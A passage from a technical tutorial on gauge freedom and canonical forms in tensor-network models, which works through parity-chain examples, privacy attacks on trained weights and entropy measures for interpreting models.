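ρ(s, s′) = Σ C(s)ₐᵦ C(s′)ₐᵦ

with the sum running over the values a and b of the two bonds. The diagonal entries are the probabilities of the feature's values, here 1/2 and 1/2. The off-diagonal entries measure how far the amplitudes overlap for inputs that differ only in this feature. They are zero here because changing one bit of an even string makes it odd, and odd strings have amplitude zero. The middle tensor of the scrambled chain is not a centre, and the same calculation on it gives a norm of 1.10 and a 54% chance of a zero,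 both wrong.

The third is the error from compression. Replacing C with another tensor C′ changes the whole table of amplitudes by exactly the distance between C and C′, so one can find the best way to shrink a bond next to the centre without looking at the rest of the chain.

A canonical form makes information locally accessible in that the tensor at the centre is enough to compute all three quantities. But computing the joint distribution of two distant features still requires every tensor between them, and studying another feature alone requires moving the centre, with one factorisation per step. In a classifier, the norm and the reduced density matrix describe the weight tensor W, not the distribution of the data.

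More importantly, all three calculations sum over the bond values, so rotating the bonds does not change the answers. The canonical form lets us query the model with less computation, but it gives no meaning to any particular bond value. *Tutorial 3* describes a way to create a centre by changing the gauge only on the bonds that touch it. In a long chain, this gives all the local access described here but leaves the gauge on more distant bonds as arbitrary as before.

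### Schmidt values and the freedom that remains

The singular value decomposition goes further than QR. Cut the chain at a bond and arrange the amplitudes in a matrix, with the settings of the features on the left as rows and those on the right as columns. Its singular value decomposition is

Ψ(left, right) = Σ σₐ Lₐ(left) Rₐ(right)

The patterns Lₐ are orthonormal, as are the Rₐ. The positive numbers σₐ, in descending order, are the Schmidt values of the bond. For a probability model, their squares add to one. If the only Schmidt value is 1, the two sides are independent. Several values of similar size mean strong dependence, which a later section measures with entropy. Each bond value a now corresponds to a definite pair of patterns, Lₐ on one side and Rₐ on the other.

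To see what is still free, rotate the left patterns by an orthogonal matrix U and the right patterns by V. The sum keeps its form only if UᵀΣV = Σ, where Σ is the diagonal matrix of Schmidt values. This requires

Uₐᵦ (σₐ² − σᵦ²) = 0

for every pair of bond values. If all the Schmidt values differ, U must be diagonal, and each pair of patterns can only change sign together, or change phase if the tensors are complex. If some Schmidt values are equal, any rotation among their patterns is allowed. Evenbly (2018), in *Gauge fixing, canonical forms and optimal truncations in tensor networks*, states the same two exceptions for every network without loops.

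The signs alone leave 2²⁵⁰, or about 10⁷⁵, equivalent choices on a bond of dimension 250. A person can mostly ignore them because a sign change does not mix patterns, but they can change the output of a program that takes raw tensors as input. Huang and Kileel (2026), in *Tensor network structured neural networks*, trained neural networks that take tensor trains as inputs and return solutions to physics problems. Flipping the sign of one coordinate on the middle bond left the represented tensor unchanged but altered the predictions by 13% to 49%, depending on the problem. Equal Schmidt values are a worse problem for a human reader.

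### Two readings of the parity chain

At the first bond of the parity chain, the amplitude matrix has one row for each value of the first bit. The row for 0 has entries of 1/2 where the other two bits are 00 or 11, and the row for 1 has entries of 1/2 where they are 01 or 10. The rows are orthogonal and both have length 1/√2, so both Schmidt values are 1/√2, as they are at the second bond. Because the two values on each bond are equal, the Schmidt form allows any rotation on either bond, including the one between the running count and the two sign channels of the Hadamard version.

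The best way to shrink the bond is not unique either. In the previous section, deleting the state "even so far" from one version and the flat pattern from the other produced quite different distributions. Both deletions lose exactly half the squared norm, the smallest loss possible for a chain of bond dimension 1.

Very small changes to the model break the tie. If the first bit is 0 with probability 51% but the total is still always even, the two rows have lengths √0.51 and √0.49, and the Schmidt patterns on the left are "first bit is 0" and "first bit is 1", which is the running count. If instead the bits stay unbiased but the constant channel has 51% of the squared norm and the alternating channel has 49%, the Schmidt patterns are the two channels themselves.

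| Model | Probabilities | Schmidt values, first bond | Schmidt values, second bond | Reading selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact parity | 0.25 for each even string | 0.707, 0.707 | 0.707, 0.707 | None |
| First bit biased to 0 | 0.255 for 000 and 011, 0.245 for 101 and 110 | 0.714, 0.700 | 0.707, 0.707 | Running count, on the first bond only |
| Heavier constant channel | 0.249975 for each even string, 0.000025 for each odd one | 0.714, 0.700 | 0.714, 0.700 | Sign channels, on both bonds |

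The heavier constant channel produces an odd string only once in 10,000 samples, but that is enough to replace a running count with two superimposed waves. The bias on the first bit has no effect on the second bond, where a similar bias on the last bit would be needed. If the first bit is biased and the constant channel is also heavier, the result on the first bond can be neither reading. Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities of the first bit's values, and let c be the overlap between the two rows, meaning the sum of the products of their matching entries. The Schmidt patterns then lie at an angle θ from the running count, where

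tan 2θ = 2c / (p₀ − p₁)

An angle of zero gives the running count, and 45 degrees gives the sign channels. Applying the two changes in the table together gives 22.5 degrees, the midpoint.

Sampling noise alone can produce a larger bias than the one in the table. In 1,000 random even strings, the share that begin with 0 has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. A model that fitted such a sample exactly would almost always get the running count, because its rows would not overlap. But a trained model that assigned a little probability to odd strings could end up with patterns at any angle. Exact ties between Schmidt values are rare in trained models, but near ties have almost the same effect, because a small change in the data or the training run can rotate their patterns by a large angle.

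### Forms that leave no freedom

Pozas-Kerstjens, Hernández-Santana and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-preserving machine learning with tensor networks*, wanted a unique canonical form, so that no leftover signs in the weights could reveal information about the training data. They based it on the skeleton decomposition, which rebuilds a matrix of rank r from r of its columns, r of its rows and the inverse of the r by r block where they cross.

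If 0 is the reference value for a chain of bits, the two values of a bond stand for two beginnings of a string, 0…00 and 0…01. Adding the next bit to either one gives a longer beginning, which the next tensor expresses as a combination of the two reference beginnings at the following bond. In the parity chain, 0…01 followed by a one has the same effect on the rest of the string as a beginning made only of zeros. The tensor for a one therefore swaps the two bond values, and the tensor for a zero keeps them. The skeleton form recovers the running count exactly, whatever the starting gauge.

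This success depends on the choice of reference entries. With 1 as the reference, the parity chain gives the same reading with the labels swapped at some bonds, but for other models a change of reference can give different coordinates. The block where the chosen rows and columns cross must also be invertible. This fails in a model whose first and third bits always agree while the second is a coin toss. At the second bond the reference beginnings are 00 and 01. Both start with 0, so the third bit is 0 in either case, and the block has two identical rows and no inverse.

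Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues point out that such failures form a set of measure zero, which training will not hit exactly. A model can still come close to failure, and the inverse then contains very large numbers. Such near-failures seem likely for images. If the reference value is a black pixel, the form uses the model's outputs on images that are black except for a few pixels next to a bond. A good model of handwritten digits assigns almost no amplitude to such images. A bond of dimension 250 would also need 250 reference beginnings, so at least eight black-and-white pixels would have to vary together.

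If a canonical form assigns exactly one set of weights to each function, those weights contain nothing that one could not work out from the model's outputs. Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues prove this for privacy, to limit what attackers can learn, but it also limits what anyone can learn about the model by inspecting its weights. Canonical weights may present the function conveniently, but they reveal nothing about how training arrived at it beyond what the function itself reveals.

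Huang and Kileel remove the remaining freedom in another way. Their algorithm makes a QR sweep from left to right, then returns from right to left. At each bond on the way back, it finds the space spanned by the right-hand patterns. It builds a basis for that space by projecting the coordinate axes onto it one at a time and making the results orthonormal, rather than by taking the singular vectors. The space depends only on the represented tensor, so ties between Schmidt values no longer matter. Without requiring any matrix to be invertible, Huang and Kileel prove that any two real tensor trains for the same tensor, with the same order of features, end up with identical small tensors.

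This algorithm also returns the running count for the parity chain, because it takes its axes from the individual bit values. One could equally well describe each bit by its even part (1, 1)/√2 and its odd part (1, −1)/√2. In these coordinates the model has two nonzero entries, one for each sign channel, and the same algorithm returns the sign channels. The skeleton form fails here because the block it has to invert has only one nonzero entry. These forms leave no freedom on the bonds by taking a preferred basis from the features. That is reasonable if the feature values mean something to the reader, as "smoker" and "non-smoker" would, but harder to justify if the designer chose the feature map for convenience.

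### Networks with loops

The methods so far all work because cutting any bond of a chain or tree splits it into two parts. Cutting one bond of a ring or grid leaves the network in one piece, so there is no separate left side to make orthonormal and, in general, no exact orthogonality centre. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) therefore restricts gauge fixing by singular value decomposition to networks without loops.

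Evenbly proposed a substitute that works one bond at a time. He contracts the network with itself, leaving the chosen bond open in both copies. The result, the bond environment, describes how the rest of the network affects that bond. It yields a matrix for each end of the bond. He then chooses the gauge in which both matrices are proportional to the identity and the bond carries a diagonal matrix of positive weights in descending order. Where cutting the bond would split the network, these weights are the Schmidt values. As before, the gauge can still vary by signs for distinct weights and by rotations among equal ones. For some environments the required gauge does not exist or is not unique.

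On a loop, however, the weights can reflect something other than the represented tensor. Evenbly gives two rings of four tensors that represent the same quantum state up to scale. One has bonds of dimension 2 with two equal weights, and the other has bonds of dimension 4 with four equal weights. The additional weights come from correlations that run around the ring without reaching any feature, so they reflect the choice of representation rather than learned structure. Evenbly also defines a "cycle entropy" that is zero when none of these correlations pass through a bond, so an analyst could use it to decide which bonds to distrust.

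Such loops also occur outside textbook examples. Sokolov, Zhang and Dziarmaga (2025), in *Truncating loopy tensor networks by zero-mode gauge fixing*, measured a bond's "loopiness" by how far its environment is from a product of two separate sides. This loopiness increased with time in their simulation of a quantum magnet on a grid. They caution that practical loops are harder to isolate than idealised ones because they are neither fully separate from the features nor well defined as loops.

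A faster approximate method is belief propagation, an algorithm from statistics in which neighbouring parts of a model exchange summaries until they stop changing. In *Gauging tensor networks with belief propagation*, Tindall and Fishman (2023) used matrices as the summaries and sent one in each direction along every bond. Each tensor computes the matrix it sends to one neighbour by combining the matrices it receives from the others. On a chain or tree, one pass in each direction gives the exact Schmidt form. If the network has loops, the updates have to be repeated, and the final matrices describe each tensor's surroundings as if its neighbours were connected only through it. The resulting gauge satisfies its local conditions, but discarding its smallest weights is no longer guaranteed to give the best compression. The result is close to the best when the correlations resemble those of a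 tree.

The minimal canonical form of Acuaviva and colleagues has a firmer mathematical basis. It applies to networks that repeat a single tensor, and it selects, among all gauge-equivalent tensors, one with the smallest sum of squared entries, taking limits where necessary. Every tensor has such a form, and a tensor is in it exactly when, in each direction of the grid, the reduced density matrices of its two opposite bonds are equal up to transposition. Like the penalty on squared weights, the form leaves a rotation free, or a unitary matrix for complex tensors. On grids, the algorithm that computes the form to high precision takes time exponential in the bond dimension. Another algorithm avoids this exponential growth but slows down as the required accuracy increases.

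Work from 2026 has clarified which networks have only the expected gauge freedom. For chains that repeat one tensor, *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) gives a formalised proof that two tensors in canonical form generate the same family of states exactly when their blocks match up to gauge, weights and phases. It also warns against confusing two refinements of the canonical form that physicists use. *Tensor network manifolds and Riemannian fundamental theorem for tensor networks* (Páez Velasco, 2026) characterises the gauge freedom of several families, including two restricted kinds of grid. *Higher tensor network states in two spatial dimensions* (2026) proves a theorem of this type for a new class of two-dimensional networks with open boundaries. For unrestricted grids, the *Les Houches Lecture Notes on Tensor Networks* still describe the corresponding statement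 as a conjecture. These theorems establish how many equivalent versions of a network there are, but don't identify which one a person would find easiest to understand.

### The order of the features

A chain's canonical form also depends on the order of the features. Suppose the first two of four bits always agree and the last two always agree, with the pairs independent and each value equally likely. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the middle bond separates the pairs and has a single Schmidt value of 1. In the order 1, 3, 2, 4, it cuts through both pairs and has four Schmidt values of 1/2. The same distribution can therefore show no correlation across the middle bond or strong correlation, depending on the order. This problem does not appear in the parity model because parity does not depend on the order of the bits.

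Each bond thus describes what the features before it reveal about those after it. This is natural to study in a text or a time series, where the features come in order, but the pixels of an image have no such order. Valverde and colleagues note that flattening an image into a line keeps horizontal neighbours together but separates vertical ones. In a digit image 28 pixels wide, a pixel and the one directly below it end up 28 places apart, so any dependence between them must pass through 28 bonds. Many of the patterns on those bonds will only carry information from one row to the next.

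### Large patterns and meaningful ones

Even with a natural order and no ties, the Schmidt form can give unhelpful coordinates. It requires the patterns to be orthogonal and ranks them by their contribution to the squared norm. These are linear-algebra criteria, also used in principal component analysis, the standard method for summarising correlated measurements with a few orthogonal directions.

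Suppose a model of digits combines two typical shapes. Their upper halves are the patterns u and v, their lower halves are u′ and v′, and the model adds the two shapes with equal weight. Each half has length one. The shapes resemble each other, so the overlap between u and v is 0.6, and so is that between u′ and v′. The sum can be rearranged as

uu′ + vv′ = ½ [(u + v)(u′ + v′) + (u − v)(u′ − v′)]

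Since u + v and u − v are orthogonal, this is the Schmidt decomposition. After normalisation the Schmidt values are 0.97 and 0.24, far enough apart that the form is unique except for signs. Yet one bond value represents the average of the two shapes and the other their difference, rather than each representing one shape. Discarding the smaller Schmidt value would keep the average and lose the distinction between the shapes.

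A change of gauge could put u and v on separate bond values again, but orthogonality would be lost. To choose that gauge, an analyst would already have to know about u and v or have some reason to prefer them. Gauge changes also cannot add coordinates, so if a bond of dimension 250 held 1,000 concepts in superposition, no gauge could give each concept its own bond value.

Huang and Kileel provide indirect evidence that coordinates fitted to the problem are more useful than general canonical ones. They trained the same type of network on three representations of its input. For the first, they built the tensors from the known structure of the physics problem, so each known quantity always appeared in the same place. The second used their canonical form, and the third used the output of an ordinary sweep of singular value decompositions.

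| Problem | Built from known structure | Huang and Kileel's canonical form | Ordinary singular value decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution of a field in 4 dimensions | 0.18% | 0.30% | 0.70% |
| Evolution of probabilities for 20 spins | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.22% |
| Ground state of 16 spins | 0.007% | 0.83% | 15.03% |

The entries are test errors. The canonical form had a lower error than the ordinary decomposition in every case, which suggests that consistency helps. The problem's own coordinates gave even lower errors, by a factor of more than 100 on the ground states. The experiment tested how well a neural network learned from each description, so the result may not carry over to people. It does show that two exact descriptions of the same tensor can differ greatly in how easy they are to learn from. The coordinates here came from known physics, and nobody has a similar ready-made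 description for a model trained on patient records or images.

### Choosing a gauge for readability

Few proposals choose a gauge specifically to make the tensors readable, but some made for other purposes come close. *EinSort* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, describes a gauge that uses LU decomposition, which factors a matrix into two triangular ones. This gauge puts identity blocks into the small tensors, so some weights become zeros and ones. As a result, there are fewer weights to store, and certain bond values are tied to particular feature values.

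*Weighted sparsity and sparse tensor networks for least squares approximation* (2023) goes further and allows only zeros and ones in every tensor except a sparse central one. Under its conditions, each bond value to the left of the centre stands for one exact setting of the features before it. Such a chain is easy to read, but it cannot merge the beginnings 00 and 11 into a single state "even so far" before reaching the centre. With the centre on the tenth bit of a twenty-bit parity chain, the bond to its left would need 512 values, while tracking the running parity needs only two.

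Another approach is to build a preferred basis into the model. *Probabilistic Graphical Models and Tensor Networks* (2021) explains how to do this with copy tensors, which equal one when all their indices agree and zero otherwise, and so send the same bond value to several places. This breaks the full gauge freedom of the bond, much as ReLU does for a layer of neurons. The bond can then act as a hidden variable, and the only freedom left is to relabel its values.

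Requiring all the weights to be zero or positive has a similar effect. In the parity chain, this rules out the Hadamard version, which contains negative entries. The bond values can then only be reordered or rescaled by positive factors, so the running count is the only reading. However, amplitudes cannot cancel in a chain with no negative weights, and the chain may need larger bonds to represent the same table.

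An equally reasonable rule gives the opposite answer. It requires that bond values never mix, so that each runs along the chain as a separate channel. In the parity chain, this means making both middle matrices diagonal. The sign channels are the only solution, apart from order and scale, and ties between Schmidt values do not affect this. This is not possible at every tensor in a general chain, because neighbouring tensors share a bond and may need different coordinates on it.

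## Experiments on what the weights reveal before and after canonicalisation

So far we have written the tensors of every parity chain by hand. In *Modeling Sequences with Quantum States*, Bradley, Stoudenmire and Terilla (2019) trained one from examples, using an algorithm simple enough that they could explain where each weight came from.

### A parity chain learned from data

The training sets were random subsets of the 32,768 even 16-bit strings. The algorithm passes along the chain once, from left to right. At each position, it splits the training strings into beginnings and endings and computes the reduced density matrix of the beginnings. Up to an overall factor, each diagonal entry of this matrix is the number of endings that follow one beginning in the data, and each off-diagonal entry is the number of endings that two beginnings share. The two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues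 form the next tensor.

After two bits the possible beginnings are 00, 11, 01 and 10. An even beginning never shares an ending with an odd one, since one of the two complete strings would then be odd. The matrix therefore splits into a block for 00 and 11 and another for 01 and 10. Suppose that 00 has five endings in the training set, 11 has three, and two of these are the same. The even block has rows (5, 2) and (2, 3), and its leading eigenvector has the entry cos θ for 00 and sin θ for 11, where

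tan 2θ = 2 × (shared endings) / (endings of 00 − endings of 11)

This gives an angle of about 32 degrees. If the training set held every even string, 00 and 11 would have exactly the same endings and the angle would be 45 degrees. The odd block has its own angle φ. From the third bit onwards the counts become weighted sums, because they carry the errors of earlier steps, but the tensors keep the same pattern:

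- For bit 0, the matrix has rows (cos θ, 0) and (0, sin φ).
- For bit 1, the matrix has rows (0, cos φ) and (sin θ, 0).

At 45 degrees these are the "keep" and "flip" matrices of the handmade chain, divided by √2, so a reader can see in each tensor what the step does and how well the algorithm learned it. If θ and φ are equal at each step and differ from 45 degrees by δ, the overlap between the learned amplitudes and the correct ones is the product of cos δ over the 15 steps. An error of 5 degrees at every step gives an overlap of 0.94, and an error of 10 degrees gives 0.79.

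Bradley and colleagues used this analysis to predict the generalisation error, the distance between the learned distribution and the uniform distribution over all even strings. They found that the prediction agreed well with the average result from ten training sets at each share of the data, up to 20%. The prediction uses experimental values for the typical number of shared endings and the typical difference between the counts at later steps, although they describe it as based solely on the share of the data and the length of the strings. The study therefore explains the error in terms of the weights more convincingly than it predicts the error's size.

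This is still a rare case in which people can account for every weight of a trained tensor network. The conditions were favourable because the researchers knew that parity needs two bond values, set the bond dimension to two, and had training data with no errors. A single string with odd parity in the training set can give an even beginning and an odd beginning the same ending, which connects the two blocks. The leading eigenvalues of the blocks are nearly equal, so even a weak connection can rotate the eigenvectors far from the running count towards the sign channels of the Hadamard version.

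### Traces of an irrelevant feature

The angles in this chain depend on which strings were in the training set, so they carry information about the data as well as about parity. Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues studied a less obvious trace of this kind in the paper that introduced their skeleton-based canonical form (preprint 2022, published 2024). They asked whether weights reveal facts about the training data that are unrelated to the model's task.

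Their simplest example is a single neuron that computes an activation of vx + wz + b. Only x matters for the task, and z has the same value, +1 or −1, throughout the training data. The gradient for w is z times the gradient for b. If z is always +1, gradient descent changes w and b by equal amounts, so w − b stays fixed. Training also pushes w + b towards zero, because a constant offset only makes the predictions worse. A neuron that starts with w = 0.6 and b = 0.2 ends near w = 0.2 and b = −0.2. If z is always −1, the sum stays fixed instead and the difference shrinks, so the same neuron ends near w = 0.4 and b = 0.4. Someone who sees only the trained weights can infer the value of z from whether w and b have the same sign.

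The main experiment used records of COVID-19 cases in Argentina and Colombia. The models used each patient's country, age, gender and symptoms to predict whether the patient would die or recover. Their input also included a feature that should be irrelevant, namely whether the case was registered on an odd or an even date. The correlation between this feature and any other column was at most 0.012 in absolute value. The researchers trained dense networks with 614 parameters and MPS models with 40 parameters, in six tensors with bond dimension 2. The two types predicted outcomes about equally well.

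For each degree of imbalance between odd and even dates, the team drew 200 training sets, half with mostly odd dates and half with mostly even ones, and trained 100 models on each. They then trained an attack model to name the majority from a model's weights, and tested it on models from datasets it had not seen. With an imbalance of 80%, the results were as follows:

| Weights given to the attacker | Accuracy of the attack |
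|---|---|
| Dense network, as trained | About 78% |
| MPS, as trained | About 78% |
| MPS in the SVD canonical form | About 56% |
| MPS in the SVD canonical form, with random signs | Chance (50%) |
| MPS in the skeleton-based canonical form | Chance (50%) |

An untreated MPS was thus no more private than a dense network. Gauge freedom accounts for 20 of the 40 directions in which its weights can change, so the weights can hold many traces that do not affect the predictions. The SVD form generally removes all of this freedom except the signs, two on each of the five bonds. These signs can depend on the original tensors, so they can retain a little information. Randomising the signs removed this information, as did using the skeleton form, which leaves no signs to choose.

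The attacker had thousands of similar models with known answers to learn from, so Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues regard the figures as upper bounds on what a realistic attacker could achieve. A better attack model might still find something that theirs missed, although they used a stronger one on the MPS (a six-layer neural network) than on the dense networks (logistic regression). More importantly, they never put the dense networks into a canonical form, so the experiment cannot show how much of those networks' leak was in redundant weights and how much was in the function they computed.

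### Why canonical weights hold only the function

The drop in accuracy has a general explanation, which the paper calls Observation 1. Let θ be the trained weights and π(θ) the function they compute, meaning the complete record of which input gives which output. A canonical form that leaves no freedom amounts to a rule α that takes a function and returns one particular set of weights for it. The canonical weights are therefore α(π(θ)). Let f be any method of inspecting weights, from looking at one entry to running an attack model. The proof takes three steps:

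1. Applied to the canonical weights, the inspection returns f(α(π(θ))).
2. The trained weights θ enter this expression only through the function π(θ).
3. Someone who knows the function but has never seen the weights can apply α and then f, and will get the same answer.

Canonical weights therefore contain no information that the function does not already determine. Two models that compute the same function have identical canonical weights, however different their training data were. The argument also covers the SVD form with random signs, because the possible results and their probabilities are the same for every starting gauge. The outcome therefore carries no information about the gauge that training produced.

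An outsider could carry out the third step for the skeleton form. The form builds each interior tensor from the entries of the large tensor in which at most three neighbouring indices differ from their reference values. For the COVID-19 model this requires at most 32 raw scores, and anyone who could obtain them could write down the canonical weights without access to the original ones. Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues also prove that the map from function to canonical weights is smooth wherever it is defined. They conclude that extracting information from the canonical weights is as hard as extracting it from the function.

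Canonical weights can still contain traces of the training data, because the function itself can contain them. For example, the single neuron with w = 0.2 and b = −0.2 has no offset when z is +1 and an offset of −0.4 when z is −1. With w = b = 0.4, the offset is 0.8 when z is +1 and zero when z is −1. Anyone who can try both values of z can tell the two neurons apart, so a canonical form would not hide the difference. The proof alone would therefore not have predicted the fall to chance on the COVID-19 records, which is a finding about those models and that attack.

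The proof applies to any architecture, tensor network or not, for which one can compute a single representative of each function. For dense networks, Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues suggest training a second network on the outputs of the first, but this takes additional computation and data and may reduce accuracy. For an MPS, computing the canonical form takes little computation and leaves the predictions unchanged.

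Pareja Monturiol, Pozas-Kerstjens and Pérez-García (2025), in *Tensorization of Neural Networks for Improved Privacy and Interpretability*, extended the attack to speech. They trained dense networks to classify CommonVoice recordings by the speaker's gender, and found that the weights depended significantly on which accent predominated in the training set. They then converted the networks into tensor trains, trained these further and used gauge freedom to obscure the remaining traces of the accent. The tensor trains were about as accurate as the original networks and leaked substantially less about the accent.

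This suggests that the approach also works on a larger problem, with 500 input variables instead of five. However, this experiment isolates the effect of gauge freedom less well than the COVID-19 experiment, in which the protected and unprotected MPS models computed exactly the same function. Here, conversion and further training both change the function, so some of the protection may have come from them.

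### What an inspector keeps and loses

When a model's owner canonicalises its weights, an inspector loses no information about what the model does. The function is the same, and an inspector who receives scrambled tensors can compute the canonical form without help. But canonicalisation can destroy evidence of how the model was trained. For example, an auditor who wants to check whether one group of patients dominated the training data can no longer do so if the function itself gives no sign of it. In their cancer study, Pareja Monturiol and colleagues warn that attacks like theirs could help people infer whether a small cohort took part in training a deployed model. An auditor would use the same method as such an attacker, so a defence against the attacker also stops the auditor.

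This distinction largely explains why gauge freedom is said both to hide information and to help interpretation. The review by Valverde and colleagues, which Pozas-Kerstjens also co-wrote, makes both claims side by side. Gauge freedom can completely hide the particular gauge in which training left the tensors, but no change of gauge can remove the function, which is what people usually want to interpret.

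Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues compare their result to obfuscation in cryptography, which means rewriting a program so that nothing can be learned from its text beyond what its inputs and outputs show. Cryptographers call such a text "unintelligible" in a technical sense, but it may still be easy for a person to read. For example, the skeleton form of the parity chain meets the definition and is legible because it is the running count.

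Gauge freedom can still make the function harder to see in the weights, as the scrambled parity chain showed. Physicists deal with this by looking for properties that do not depend on the gauge. To demonstrate interpretability, Pareja Monturiol and colleagues rebuilt the AKLT state, a well-understood state of a quantum spin chain, from some of its amplitudes. They then identified its phase from how the local tensors respond to a symmetry of the state.

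We can try the same idea on the parity chain by reversing the sign of every tensor entry that belongs to a bit of one. Even strings contain an even number of ones, so all the amplitudes stay the same. The middle matrix for a one changes from X to −X, but a gauge change with the matrix Z, which has 1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, can undo this because ZXZ = −X. In a scrambled chain, a different matrix undoes the sign change, but its eigenvalues are still 1 and −1, and its eigenvectors correspond to the even and odd states of the running count. An inspector could find them without knowing how the tensors were scrambled.

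However, the model has other symmetries. Flipping the first two bits together also leaves every amplitude unchanged. On the first bond of the original chain, the matrix X compensates for this flip, and its eigenvectors are the two sign channels. An inspector who understands gauge freedom knows which differences between tensors to ignore, but the reading still depends on which symmetry they choose to examine.

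### Networks that read tensors

In experiments from 2026, Huang and Kileel replaced the human inspector with neural networks. These networks read descriptions of physics problems rather than the weights of a trained model. Reversing one sign on a bond was enough to change their predictions. When Huang and Kileel first canonicalised both the original and the sign-reversed input, the difference between the predictions was exactly zero for every pair they tested.

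They also tested how much it helps to build the bonds between tensors into a network's design. For the evolution of a field in four dimensions, they gave the same tensors to several networks with about 490,000 parameters each. Their own network, which multiplies neighbouring tensors along their shared bonds, had an average error of 0.18%. A transformer that read the tensors as a sequence had an error of 0.74%, a convolutional network 1.4%, and a network that read them as one long list of numbers 7.3%. A network that ignores the structure of the chain can therefore miss much of what the tensors contain.

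The Fourier neural operator, an established method that does not read the tensors, had an even lower error of 0.09%, although it took almost four times as long to train. It received the value of the field at each of 65,536 grid points. This fits Observation 1, since the tensors contain nothing that the full table of field values lacks. The tensors' advantage is their smaller size. With 12 dimensions, the grid would have about 280 trillion points, too many for the Fourier method, while the tensor train remains small.

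Göbel, Ebelt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Physics*, came closer to weight inspection because they used the weights of trained normalizing flows, which are networks that turn random noise into samples from a chosen distribution. The distribution came from a simple theory of a field on a square lattice, with two adjustable constants. For each lattice size, the team trained flows for 361 combinations of the constants. The flows are not MPS models, but each builds its main weight tensor from three smaller ones joined by two bonds, so it has gauge freedom. The team removed this freedom with a change of basis that turns part of two of the smaller tensors into identity blocks. They also sorted a set of internal frequencies in ascending order and fixed their signs.

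They then trained several methods to summarise a flow's 19,689 weights in a few numbers and to generate weights for new combinations of the constants. An autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild its input, and the variational version adds noise to the compressed form. The method that Göbel and colleagues propose learns a summary that is predictable from the two constants. The scores below measure how well the generated flows sampled the correct distribution, where 1 is perfect.

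| Method | Raw weights | Canonical weights |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Autoencoder | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Göbel and colleagues' method | 0.78 | 0.88 |

Canonicalisation helped the proposed method but made the other three much worse. Göbel and colleagues attribute this to the canonical weights changing less smoothly as the constants change. The sorting step is a likely cause, since two frequencies that cross will suddenly swap places. The raw weights did not have this problem. All the flows descended from one of two pretrained networks, so those with the same parent probably still had much the same gauge. The highest score in the table comes from an autoencoder that read raw weights. A shared origin can evidently make weights easier to learn from than a canonical form does, but this does not help someone inspecting a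 single model of unknown origin.

Even after canonicalisation, the autoencoder sorted the weights into two clusters, one for each ancestor. If the canonical form is unique, Observation 1 implies that the two families compute different functions. This is quite possible, because two flows can transform the same noise differently and still produce the same distribution. Each ancestor also covered a different half of the range of one constant, so the clusters do not reflect ancestry alone.

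Göbel and colleagues present their method as a way to find physics in the weights. Its summary could use 16 numbers but varied in only about two dimensions, matching the number of adjustable constants, whereas the autoencoders used three to five. This is limited evidence, because the method had access to the constants during training and its objective rewards keeping what they predict. The distances between summaries for different lattice sizes also gave estimates of a critical exponent, which describes behaviour near a phase transition and has a known value of 1 in this case. The median estimate was 0.98 or 1.21, depending on how the team located the transition, and individual estimates ranged from 0.55 to 2.34.

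A simpler analysis, which used no trained summary, gave a clearer result. Göbel and colleagues measured how quickly the weights change as the constants vary. They expected the fastest change near the phase transition, where the behaviour of the field changes most sharply. Only two of six groups of weights showed this. Their rates of change correlated with the susceptibility, a standard indicator of the transition, at 0.67 and 0.51, while the correlations for the other four groups were slightly negative.

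The two informative groups of weights control the field's average value and the strength of each of its wave patterns. They lie outside the part of the flow that has bonds, and canonicalisation does not affect them. The designers gave these weights a definite role before training, so nobody had to choose a gauge to read them.

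## What entropy and mutual information measure in a trained model

Entropy and mutual information, like the weights that Göbel and colleagues could read, are unaffected by a change of gauge. Both are computed from the reduced density matrices of one or more features. *Tensor Networks for Explainable Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* (Aizpurua, Palmer and Orús, 2024) calls these matrices "easily readable right away", unlike the weights of a neural network. This is true of the diagonal entries, which are probabilities. Entropies computed from the whole matrix are harder to interpret because they also depend on its off-diagonal entries.

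### Contracting the matrix from the chain

At the centre of a canonical form, the reduced density matrix of one feature depends on a single tensor. In any other gauge, one can compute it for feature k by multiplying the chain by a copy of itself:

1. Start at the left end with L = 1. At each tensor before k, replace L with Σₛ A(s)ᵀ L A(s). The result is a χ by χ matrix that summarises everything to the left of k.
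2. Start at the right end with R = 1. At each tensor after k, replace R with Σₛ A(s) R A(s)ᵀ.
3. Combine both with the tensor of feature k, but do not sum over its values:

ρ(s, s′) = Tr[A_k(s)ᵀ L A_k(s′) R]

Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the model is not normalised, one divides ρ by its own trace.

For two features j and k, both have to stay open. When the calculation reaches j, it forms a separate matrix A_j(s)ᵀ L A_j(s′) for each pair of values s and s′, and passes all d² matrices through the tensors between j and k. At k, it combines each matrix with R as in step 3. If both features are bits, the result is a matrix with four rows and four columns.

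Processing each tensor takes about 2dχ³ multiplications. In a digit model with 784 black-and-white pixels and a bond dimension of 250, a full pass takes about 49 billion multiplications, which a computer can do in seconds. One pass in each direction gives L and R at every position, and therefore the matrix for each individual pixel. For a pair of features, the tensors between them require up to d² times as many multiplications. Each feature added to a group multiplies the number of rows in the group's matrix by d, so the matrix for 20 bits would have about a million rows.

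A change of gauge turns L into GᵀLG, and the next tensor absorbs G⁻¹ on its left side, so G and G⁻¹ cancel. The same happens on the right, so ρ is the same in every gauge.

### The measures

The von Neumann entropy of ρ is

S(ρ) = −Σ λ log₂ λ

where λ runs over the eigenvalues. The quantum mutual information between two groups of features, A and B, is

I(A:B) = S(A) + S(B) − S(AB)

Shannon entropy applies the first formula to the diagonal entries of ρ instead of its eigenvalues, and classical mutual information uses the second formula with Shannon entropies. Shannon entropy equals von Neumann entropy if ρ is diagonal and is larger otherwise.

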